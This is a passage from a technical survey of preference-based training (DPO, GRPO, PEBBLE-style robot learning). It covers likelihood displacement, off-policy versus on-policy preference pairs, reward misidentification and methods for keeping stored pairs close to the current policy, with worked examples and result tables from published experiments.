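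In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of a word's vector measures how negative the word is and the second how emphatic it is. "No" is $(2, 0)$, "Never" is $(3, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(-2, 0)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ along $(2,0) - (3,1) = (-1,-1)$. A full step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended. But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2, because the step favors less negative words and "Yes" is the least negative of the three.

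Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. In each run, they trained on a single prompt, with one token as the preferred response and another as the rejected one. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, training to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, even though no pair contained it. This limits one of Pan and colleagues' theorems, according to which DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if no pair contains it.

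For responses of several tokens, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and rejected response. The score has the same form as the bracket above with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts displacement. To test this, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so a program can't find the harmful pairs by comparing their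 wording.

The most serious example comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals were preferred to harmful answers. When both responses were refusals, as happened for more than 70 per cent of the requests, a reward model picked the better one. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. Pairs of refusals resemble "No" and "Never", and training the models to prefer one to the other shifted probability towards compliance.

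### Filtering and other remedies

Razin and colleagues' remedy was to train only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for response length. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Most of the removed pairs were two refusals or two harmful answers.

Filtering this strictly is practical when a model can write two responses in seconds, but less so when every pair requires a simulator or a robot. A data set the size of SafeBranch's would shrink from 475 training pairs to about 24. Strict filtering may also be unnecessary where displacement does no harm, because the probability often moves to responses that are just as good. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested the score on general instruction data with an 8-billion-parameter model. Selecting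 90 per cent of the pairs gave results about two points higher on both reported measures than selecting 50 per cent. The paper argues for keeping difficult pairs and controlling the order in which the model sees them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that similar pairs can contain useful information, even when a margin-based loss can't extract it safely.

The main alternative is to change the loss. Adding an imitation term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, rewards the preferred response for its own probability. The first-order change becomes

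$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \eta\,\big[(c + \lambda)\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - c\, g^+ \cdot g^-\big]$$

If $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is one and a half times $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, the preferred response gains probability as long as $\lambda$ exceeds $c/2$. Since $c$ shrinks as the margin grows, a fixed $\lambda$ gradually turns training into imitation. In the refusal experiment, the $\lambda$ term prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) and several other recent methods alter DPO's gradient or objective for the same purpose, and have mostly been tested on chat and summarisation. All of these methods still need informative pairs, because two nearly equivalent refusals teach little about when to refuse.

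### From single responses to branched trajectories

Razin and colleagues studied single responses. The closest evidence about longer runs comes from *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which agents learned to answer questions with a search engine. They learned through GRPO rather than DPO, but both methods make the steps of failed runs less likely. Training reliably collapsed within 300 steps, and the probability of correct runs began to fall well before that, while the reward was still rising.

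Deng and colleagues trace this to correct actions in failed runs. By step 140, about 60 per cent of the failed runs began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful run, and GRPO penalised that search along with the later mistake. The probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second. The researchers also applied a single training step to each of several questions and measured the probability of the correct runs before and after. Between steps 120 and 140, that probability fell on more than half of the questions.

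The remedy penalises any drop in the probability of an action from a run with at least average reward, and applies the penalty only to the tokens responsible for the drop. It prevented collapse in all four models tested. Compared with the best checkpoint before collapse, the average share of exact answers on seven benchmarks rose from 33.6 to 44.1 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 39.6 to 48.3 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The experiment is good evidence that falling probabilities cause the collapse. The evidence that similar first actions cause the fall is weaker, because it shows only that the two developed together.

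A branched DPO pair would avoid this problem because the correct first search would be part of the shared prefix, which cancels. In two separate runs, the search counts in favour in the preferred run and against in the rejected one. The risk is instead in the steps after the branch point. Both continuations start from the same context, so their embeddings are likely to be similar, especially if the agent does much the same thing in each.

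The CHES score needs some care with such pairs. Let $H$ be the sum of the embeddings in the prefix, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ the sums in the two continuations. If a program treats each side as one long response, the score is

$$\langle H + S^+,\, H + S^-\rangle - \lVert H + S^+\rVert^2 = \langle H,\, S^- - S^+\rangle + \big(\langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \lVert S^+\rVert^2\big)$$

The bracketed term is the score of the continuations alone. The other term grows with the length of the prefix, although the prefix has no direct effect on the loss. Embeddings usually have positive inner products, so with a long prefix this term mostly reflects which continuation is longer. The program should therefore treat the prefix as part of the prompt. If each action is a single token, the score is always zero, because the model predicts both tokens from the same embedding. Displacement then depends on the token vectors,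 as with "No" and "Never".

Robots with continuous actions face a version of the same problem that is easy to calculate. Suppose a policy picks a steering angle from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed standard deviation of 2 degrees. The preferred angle is 10 degrees and the rejected one 12. The difference in log-probability is

$$\log\frac{\pi(10)}{\pi(12)} = \frac{(12-\mu)^2 - (10-\mu)^2}{2 \times 2^2} = \frac{11 - \mu}{2}$$

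The margin grows without limit as $\mu$ falls. A policy that starts at 5 degrees can increase it from 3 to 5.5 by moving to 0 degrees, further from both angles. Even a policy that starts at 11 degrees passes through 10 and keeps going unless the reference policy or an imitation term holds it back. The margin keeps increasing during this drift, so a fall in the log-probability of the preferred side is a better way to detect it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks that log-probability relative to the reference policy at checkpoints throughout training.

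## What happens when pairs show behaviour the policy does not produce

Suppose the household robot now wipes the plate in most runs and no longer drops the peach, but most of its training pairs date from its first weeks, when it often did drop it. The labels are still right, since dropping the peach is worse than holding on to it, but they don't help with the mistakes the robot still makes.

A reward model trained on such pairs can be accurate on average but often wrong about the behaviour the policy now produces. If 95 per cent of the pairs show old behaviour and the model ranks all of those correctly, it can misrank 40 per cent of the pairs that show current behaviour and still be right 98 per cent of the time overall. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards whichever of its current behaviours score highest, including those the model scores highly by mistake.

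DPO has a similar problem, although it uses no separate reward model. Suppose the robot places the peach immediately 90 per cent of the time, wipes the plate with a cloth 9.8 per cent of the time, and wipes it with a towel or a curtain 0.1 per cent of the time each. A preference pair ranks the towel above the curtain. If each action had its own logit, training could raise the odds of towel against curtain from 1:1 to 100:1 without changing the odds of placing against using the cloth. The combined probability of those two common actions would fall only from 99.8 to 99.0 per cent. In a neural network, the actions share parameters, so the pair also affects the common ones, but only through generalisation, and the loss does not measure whether that effect is an improvement.

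### Hu and colleagues: labels on old behaviour

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in PEBBLE, the simulated-robot method that SURF extends. PEBBLE stores past runs in a buffer, cuts segments from them and asks an overseer which of two segments is better. Query-policy misalignment means that these segments show behaviour the current policy is unlikely to produce.

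In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, a point starts at (1, 1) on a plane and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The overseer is a program with access to the true reward, the negative distance to the goal, and it labels only eight pairs of five-step segments. They chose the first pair at random, then compared three ways of choosing the rest: at random from the buffer, by disagreement between reward models, and from recently collected segments only.

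Random and disagreement-based selection mostly picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned considerably faster with recent segments. Its reward model penalised detours more strictly, which was more useful for finding the direct route, although the model did not match the true reward everywhere. Eight labels are too few to describe the whole plane, so they are more useful along the path the point takes.

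An error bound gives the reasoning. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. $Q^\pi_r$ and $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ are the values of actions under each reward if the agent follows $\pi$, and $\hat Q$ is the agent's estimate of $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$. All errors are averages over the visitation distribution $d_\pi$, written $\lVert f \rVert_{d_\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}|f|$. If $\lVert \hat r - r\rVert_{d_\pi} \le \epsilon$ and $\lVert Q^\pi_{\hat r} - \hat Q\rVert_{d_\pi} \le \alpha$, then

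$$\lVert Q^\pi_r - \hat Q \rVert_{d_\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The reward error contributes $\epsilon$ at the current step, $\gamma\epsilon$ at the next, then $\gamma^2\epsilon$, and so on, for a total of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the estimated value. This sum requires that $d_\pi$ stay the same after one more step under the policy, as a long-run distribution does.

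The bound does not include reward errors in states the policy never visits, so labels from those states can reduce the bound only through generalisation. But the bound covers only how well the agent evaluates its current behaviour. To improve, the agent also has to evaluate actions it rarely takes, which have almost no weight in $d_\pi$.

### Recent queries and recent experience

The remedy, QPA, draws all queries from the most recent runs. In most tasks, Hu and colleagues used the last ten runs, whereas their version of PEBBLE chose from 100. Generating new runs with the current policy for every round of queries would match that policy's behaviour more closely but require more simulation.

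Recent queries reduce $\epsilon$. To reduce $\alpha$ as well, QPA changes the experience from which the agent learns $\hat Q$. PEBBLE samples past steps uniformly, so most of them come from old policies. QPA takes half its steps from the recent runs and half from the whole buffer until the last labels have been collected, then returns to uniform sampling. It also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs, extending SURF's temporal cropping.

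The table gives the average result at the end of training. The first six rows are scores, and the last three are success rates in per cent. The last column gives the results for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labelled pairs | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
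| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 100 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA did best of the three preference-based methods on every task. However, each average covers only five training runs, and most standard deviations on the door and drawer tasks were around 40 points, so QPA's lead of five to seven points over PEBBLE on those tasks could easily be due to chance. The evidence for QPA's advantage is stronger on the walking and running tasks.

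QPA changes three things at once, so Hu and colleagues tested the changes separately. When they added only the recent queries to PEBBLE on three of the walking and running tasks, the queried segments became much more probable under the current policy, and performance improved considerably. Recent experience added to the gain, while the extra cropping helped on most tasks but not all.

In another test, 20 or 50 per cent of the queries came from the whole buffer, in the hope of finding high-reward behaviour. The learning curves fell below those of agents that used only recent queries. A random old segment shows high-reward behaviour only by chance, and when it doesn't, the label is wasted. But segments from the last few runs are often so similar that comparing them reveals little. Cutting the buffer from ten runs to five did not always help.

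A program supplied the labels in all of these tests. QPA also beat PEBBLE on the cheetah task with 100 human labels, although the researchers provided those labels themselves. The segments in the experiments came from separate moments rather than a shared branch point, but the argument also applies to stored counterfactual pairs. If a pair branches from a state the robot no longer reaches, it still compares two actions cleanly, but the robot no longer has to choose between them.

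The old segments came from earlier policies, most of them worse than the current one. The experiments therefore show the downside of labelling behaviour the agent no longer produces. They don't test pairs that show better behaviour than the current policy can produce.

### A mathematics experiment with language models

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested how on-policy data affects DPO by varying the sources of the preferred and rejected answers separately. For the on-policy answers, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and the worst. The off-policy preferred answers were the data set's solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen, a weaker model from another family. The table shows the percentage of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

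| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 33B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 44.5 | 32.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| Data set | Baichuan2-33B | 44.2 | 32.9 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 44.5 | 28.3 |
| Data set | Qwen | 46.6 | 26.8 |

Pairs from Baichuan2-33B worked best for both models, but Baichuan2-33B did almost as well with pairs in which neither side was its own. The 0.9-point difference is about one standard error for the roughly 3,000 test problems. Only pairs with one side from the model and the other from elsewhere failed to help it. With such pairs, a model can lower the loss by learning to tell its own style from another, without learning any mathematics. But style also separates the data set's solutions from Qwen's answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

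The differences are larger for the 13-billion-parameter model, but it wrote none of the answers itself. Yan and colleagues reused the 33-billion-parameter model's answers, partly because the smaller model could not write enough good ones. They argue that the models' shared training data makes their outputs similar. Still, the smaller model may have gained from the quality of those answers rather than from their similarity to its own.

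Yan and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy pairs by three tendencies of DPO: the probability of the rejected answer drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that answer, and probability disperses to answers outside the data. If $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, the slopes of the loss have the ratio

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

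When the rejected answer is a hundredth as likely as the preferred one, the loss is a hundred times as steep in the rejected answer's probability, $\pi^-$, as in the preferred answer's. An off-policy rejected answer reaches this imbalance sooner because its probability starts low. In a toy network with four prompts and ten answers, the effects were mildest when the preferred and rejected answers both started at the "on-policy" probability of 12 per cent instead of 2. In that setting, the probability of the correct answer peaked at about 60 per cent.

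However, the ratio of slopes exaggerates the imbalance, because a change of one percentage point is a much larger relative change for an unlikely answer. The two slopes are equal and opposite when measured against log-probabilities. Likelihood displacement better explains why the preferred answer loses probability.

### Coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) treats the problem as one of coverage, meaning how well the training pairs include the answers a policy might give. An example with three possible answers, A, B and C, shows why coverage matters more for DPO than for reinforcement learning. The pairs mark A as better than B, and none of them includes C.

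| Policy | A | B | C | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| First trained policy | 82% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.35 |
| Second trained policy | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.22 |

Both trained policies favour A over B by 10 to 1, so they have the same DPO loss, even though one of them nearly always answers C. DPO penalises divergence from the reference policy only through the answers in the pairs. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy being trained, so nearly every sample from that policy would be C, and the divergence penalty would apply to it.

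Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if its pairs cover every response the policy could produce. For reinforcement learning with a reward model, it is enough to cover the policies close to the reference. That guarantee is weaker in practice if the reward model overrates C, which is missing from its training comparisons too. DPO can also succeed without full coverage if the network generalises well.

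### When answers from other models work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether a model gains more from its own answers than from existing ones depends on the model and the stage of training. They trained three language models with DPO in two rounds. In each round, the pairs came from an existing data set of answers by various models or from two new answers by the model in training. Both sources used the same prompts, and a small preference model labelled all pairs, so the comparison isolates the source of the answers fairly well.

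The table gives the length-adjusted gain on AlpacaEval 2 in percentage points. The last column shows how often the preference model ranked the model's own answers above the existing ones before that round.

| Model and previous round | Score before | Gain from existing answers | Gain from own answers | Own answers win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, existing | 27.7 | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
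| Llama-3-8B, own | 34.0 | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr-7B, none | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B, existing | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B, own | 13.7 | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2, none | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Phi-2, existing | 6.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Phi-2, own | 4.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

Llama-3 had already been through preference training and always gained more from its own answers. Zephyr had only been trained to imitate conversations, and in the first round it gained more than twice as much from existing answers as from its own. After that round, its own answers helped more. Training on existing answers and then on its own took Zephyr to 33.3 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent after two rounds on its own answers. Phi-2 did slightly better with existing answers throughout, but most of its changes are too small to interpret on a test of 805 prompts.

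Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely produces good answers and needs diverse examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good answers and benefits most from high-quality examples. To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of where the answers came from, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. GPT-4 preferred Llama-3's answers to the better answers in the existing data 58.8 per cent of the time, but the two answers in each Llama-3 pair were more alike than those in the existing pairs.

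In Zephyr's first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised its score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own answers did and less than half as much as existing answers did, so neither high quality nor an outside source was enough. After a round on existing answers, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points. That was more than another round of existing answers added, but less than the 12.5 points from Zephyr's own answers. At that stage, on-policy answers seem to have had an advantage beyond quality.

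Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between the two sides of a pair, so it describes contrast within pairs more than variety across the data set. The existing pairs usually contain answers from two different models, while Llama-3's pairs contain two answers from the same model. The first-round result may therefore show that a clear contrast helps a weak model.

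A practical way to choose a source is to compare the model's own answers with the existing ones and use the model's own if they win more than half the time. This requires sampling two answers to each of 2,000 prompts, which takes about 3 per cent as much compute as one pass of DPO training. The rule was right in eight of the nine cases in the table. The exception was Zephyr after training on its own answers, where existing answers helped more despite losing 58 per cent of comparisons. In two further small models, the rule favoured existing answers every time, and they always gave the better result, though in one case both sources lowered the score.

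### Learning from contrast

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) proposes that a pair can improve a model through the difference between its two answers, even if neither is as good as what the model already writes. Suppose a model that checks its work twice per answer is trained on a pair in which the preferred answer contains one check and the rejected answer contains none. Imitating the preferred answer would teach the model to check less. DPO instead moves the model in the direction from no checks to one, and if the model generalises that direction, it may start checking three times.

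OLMo 3, an open language model, was trained with this approach on pairs from other models. The approach relies on the policy generalising from answers it is unlikely to produce, which coverage theory cannot guarantee. The difference between preferred and rejected answers also has to reflect the intended behaviour. If the preferred answers are longer as well as more careful, the model may only learn to write longer answers.

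This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferred answer matters more than the gap between the two answers. But many of their preferred answers were better than the model's usual ones, so the model could improve by imitating them. A model that already surpasses both answers can't improve by imitating either, so it can learn only from the contrast between them.

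A model stronger or weaker than the policy can supply the branches of a counterfactual pair, as long as the difference between the branches reflects the decision at issue. For instance, Ko and colleagues' small agent learned from branches that a much larger model generated.

### What current behaviour cannot show

On-policy pairs have the opposite weakness, since they can't show behaviour the policy never produces. If the household robot never wipes a plate, every pair compares two ways of putting a peach on a dirty plate. Training on these pairs can make the robot place the peach more neatly, but the labeller can't mark wiping as better because neither trajectory includes it.

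Hu and colleagues' agents avoided this problem partly because their learning algorithm rewards the policy for varying its actions. Performance suffered when the researchers removed that reward. Restricting queries to recent behaviour thus worked for a policy that kept trying new things, but a language model that gives nearly the same answer every time does not supply new behaviour. ReQueST addresses the same weakness by searching for unusual states to ask about.

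Narrow data can also leave the cause of a preference undetermined. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the example of a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Let $x$ be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. Suppose the reward model has the form

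$$\hat r = -\big(w_1 |x| + w_2\, x\big)$$

The correct weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which reward getting close to the mouth. In front of the face, $|x| = x$, so the data determine only $w_1 + w_2$. The weights $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$ therefore predict every label equally well. But if the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the head, the correct weights give a reward of −20 and the wrong ones give +20.

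Tien and colleagues found this error in their experiments. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained neural reward models on 52,326 labelled pairs made from 324 runs, which ranged from expert to random behaviour. In most feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward the signed difference. The robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

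| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward model rather than in the policy's training. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs. In one comparison of two reward models, the larger was closer to the true reward on the training behaviour but further from it on the behaviour that optimisation produced.

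More pairs of the same kind would not help the feeding robot. Counterfactual pairs would have the same gap if they all branched in front of the face, however cleanly they isolated each decision. One pair with a spoon behind the head could distinguish the two explanations, but the initial policy might never move the spoon there.

Once the policy starts moving the spoon behind the head, queries that use its recent runs should expose the error. In a preliminary test of this, Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and the existing runs, and updated the reward model and the policy. The problem still seemed to be present after 50 rounds. On-policy labels may therefore need to make up a larger share of the data, or the reward model may need different inputs. No choice of pairs can teach a reward model about something it doesn't observe.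 When the researchers hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent.

### Which source to use

Recent on-policy pairs are the better choice when, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, labels are scarce, the policy already succeeds sometimes, and the alternative is a store of its older, worse runs. The case for them is even stronger with DPO, because DPO has no other check on what the policy does outside the pairs.

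Off-policy pairs are more useful when the policy's own attempts are nearly all bad, as with Zephyr before its first round. They are also needed when the policy will face situations it does not meet in training, or when its current behaviour fits several explanations of what people want. The pairs should then show something specific that the policy's behaviour lacks, such as a plate being wiped or a spoon behind the head. The random old segments in Hu and colleagues' test were also off-policy, but they were not chosen to show anything missing.

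The best source of training data can change as the policy changes during training. Zephyr did best when it learned from other models' answers first and its own afterwards. SafeBranch's warm-up follows a similar order, with the robot first imitating safe actions that it rarely chose unprompted. InCo-DPO is designed to balance on-policy and off-policy text within the same data.

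## Keeping pairs close to the current policy

As the policy changes, a program that stores pairs needs to measure how much they differ from the policy's current behaviour to determine when to keep, replace or reweight them.

### Measuring closeness

One measure is how probable a stored continuation is under the current policy. For a continuation $u$ of $n$ tokens after the shared prefix $c$, the log-probability is

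$$L(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(u_t \mid c, u_{<t})$$

and the average per token is $L(u)/n$. For a robot, actions take the place of tokens. A low value alone does not mean that the continuation is out of date, since a policy that chooses evenly among twenty wordings gives each one only 5 per cent. The change since the continuation was new is more informative, but the program can calculate it only if it saved the original log-probabilities.

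Suppose an update lowers the log-probability of a 200-token continuation by 0.02 per token. The total falls by 4, so the policy is now only $e^{-4}$, or 1.8 per cent, as likely to write this continuation as before. The ratio per token is $e^{-0.02}$, or 0.98. A filter could therefore discard the pair based on the ratio for the whole continuation but keep it based on the ratio per token.

A filter that requires a continuation to be at least half as probable as when it was sampled would discard any 200-token continuation that had lost more than 0.0035 nats of log-probability per token, so a small policy update could discard every stored pair. A filter that requires a per-token probability ratio of at least 0.95 would keep 200-token continuations that had become 28,000 times less likely. Filtering on total probability is often too strict for long texts, because a policy can carry out the same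 plan in many wordings, each of them improbable. The probability of the action at the branch point is then a better guide to whether the pair still shows a choice the policy makes.

Exact weighting, however, requires the total. To estimate an average over the current policy's behaviour from old samples, the program has to weight each sample by its probability ratio. The continuation above would count 0.018 times, and one that gained 0.02 per token would count 55 times. If one sample in a hundred has a weight of 55 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 8 per 100 samples. Per-token weights of 0.98 and 1.02 avoid this problem but leave the old distribution almost unchanged.

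The prefix needs a separate check because the continuation's ratio shows only whether the policy would still act this way from the branch point, not whether it still reaches that point. If each of 20 actions in the prefix has become 5 per cent less likely, the policy repeats the exact prefix 36 per cent as often as before, although it may reach the same state through different actions.

A second measure is the divergence between the policy that generated the data, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the current one:

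$$D(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[L_{\text{old}}(u) - L(u)\big]$$

This is the average drop in log-probability over the stored continuations. An average of 4 can mean that every continuation lost 4, or that a tenth of them lost 40 and the rest lost nothing, so a program can use it to decide when to refresh the whole store but not which pairs to drop. It is also a poor measure of new behaviour. Suppose the household robot never used to wipe the plate, now wipes it half the time and otherwise acts as before. Every old continuation is half as likely, so the divergence is only $\log 2$, or 0.69, even though the stored pairs have no examples of what the robot now does half the time.

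The simplest measure is age, the number of training updates since the policy generated the pair. Hu and colleagues use it when they take queries from the latest runs. Age requires no extra computation, but a hundred small updates may change the policy less than five large ones, so an age limit that works in one training run may fail in another.

### Regenerating the pairs

The most thorough remedy is to replace old pairs with new ones. Iterative DPO does this in rounds:

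1. Copy the current policy into a generator.
2. Have the generator produce several answers to each prompt, or several continuations from each branch point.
3. Score them and form pairs.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO for $s$ updates.
5. Return to step 1.

This is online DPO when $s = 1$, ordinary offline DPO when the program never refreshes the generator, and semi-online DPO in between.

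In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics problems, they used a program to check the answers and paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one. For chat prompts, they paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, all in per cent.

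| Generator refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 updates | not tested | not tested | 78.7 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |

Refreshing the generator at all mattered much more than how often it was refreshed. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. In chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates gave most of the gain, but Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 too unstable with their settings. The chat task had only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in 32 updates, so at that interval it made about three passes through the prompts with the same generator. All the results come from one starting model.

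A longer interval lets the generator write all of that interval's answers in parallel, but it does not reduce the number of rollouts, because each update still trains on new answers. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) takes this further, generating all the data for 4,096 GRPO updates in four batches. The oldest data are more than 1,000 updates old, and the method uses their saved log-probabilities to account for the change in the policy. This does not show that DPO pairs would stay usable for as long.

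Fresh pairs can gradually lose their variety. In the mathematics runs with a refreshed generator, next-token entropy fell sharply, and rewarding higher entropy did not reliably keep it stable. For counterfactual pairs, the policy would then need more draws to propose a different action at the branch point. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies semi-online DPO to protein design, samples more randomly in training than in evaluation. This makes the samples more varied, but also less typical of what the policy does in use.

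Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the mathematics runs. The preferred answers lost little probability, and adding an imitation term to the loss did not help.

### DUO: close, uncertain and varied pairs

When labels are expensive, a program can search the runs it already has for pairs worth labelling. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots, with PEBBLE as the underlying learning method, and selects pairs in three stages.

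The first stage favours trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce. It computes $O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for each stored trajectory and draws trajectories with probability

$$P(\tau) \propto \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{O(\tau) - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $O$ over the store. If four trajectories have log-probabilities of −40, −30, −20 and −10, the mean is −25, so the program never draws the first two and draws the others 25 and 75 per cent of the time. It then cuts random segments from the chosen trajectories and pairs them. Unlike a rule based on age, this one can pick an old run if the policy would still act that way.

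To find uncertain pairs, the second stage uses three reward models to predict the winner of each pair. The program drops the pairs for which all three predict the same winner, then ranks the rest by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probability.

The third stage removes repetition. The program represents each pair by the predicted difference in reward at every step, clusters similar pairs, and queries only the pair nearest the centre of each cluster. When the pairs are more alike, they form fewer clusters, so the program makes fewer queries.

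Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each. A program supplied the labels. DUO did better than five other methods on most tasks, but slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' QPA on cheetah running. On door opening, all methods performed similarly by the end, but DUO used about 2,760 labels while the others used nearly their whole label budget. Removing any of DUO's three stages made the results worse.

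Part of DUO's advantage came from asking fewer questions per round, which spreads its labels over a longer stretch of training. On the four-legged walking task, the other methods all improved when given a similar schedule, though DUO still did best. With a teacher that sometimes gave wrong answers, DUO fell slightly behind QPA on that task. In a small test with one person and 150 questions, a four-legged robot trained with DUO learned to stand and wave a hind leg, succeeding in all ten trials, while with PEBBLE it hardly stood up.

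DUO's first stage measures closeness relative to the rest of the store, so even if every stored run is out of date, the program still selects the ones that score above average. The measure also gives higher scores to steps where the policy's action distribution is narrow. Halving the spread of a normally distributed action doubles the probability density at its centre, which adds 0.69 to $O$ at every step even if both actions are equally typical. The third stage also depends on the reward model. If that model does not detect dirt, it may group a pair about wiping the plate with pairs about something else, and the program may never select that pair for a query.

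### Weighted Preference Optimization

Reweighting keeps every stored pair but lets some count more than others. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derive their weights from an imaginary procedure. Draw a prompt, let the current policy write two answers, and keep them only if the data set happens to contain a label for exactly that pair. Repeated often enough, this would select each stored pair in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Weighted Preference Optimization, or WPO, gets a similar effect without sampling by multiplying the DPO loss of each pair by two weights:

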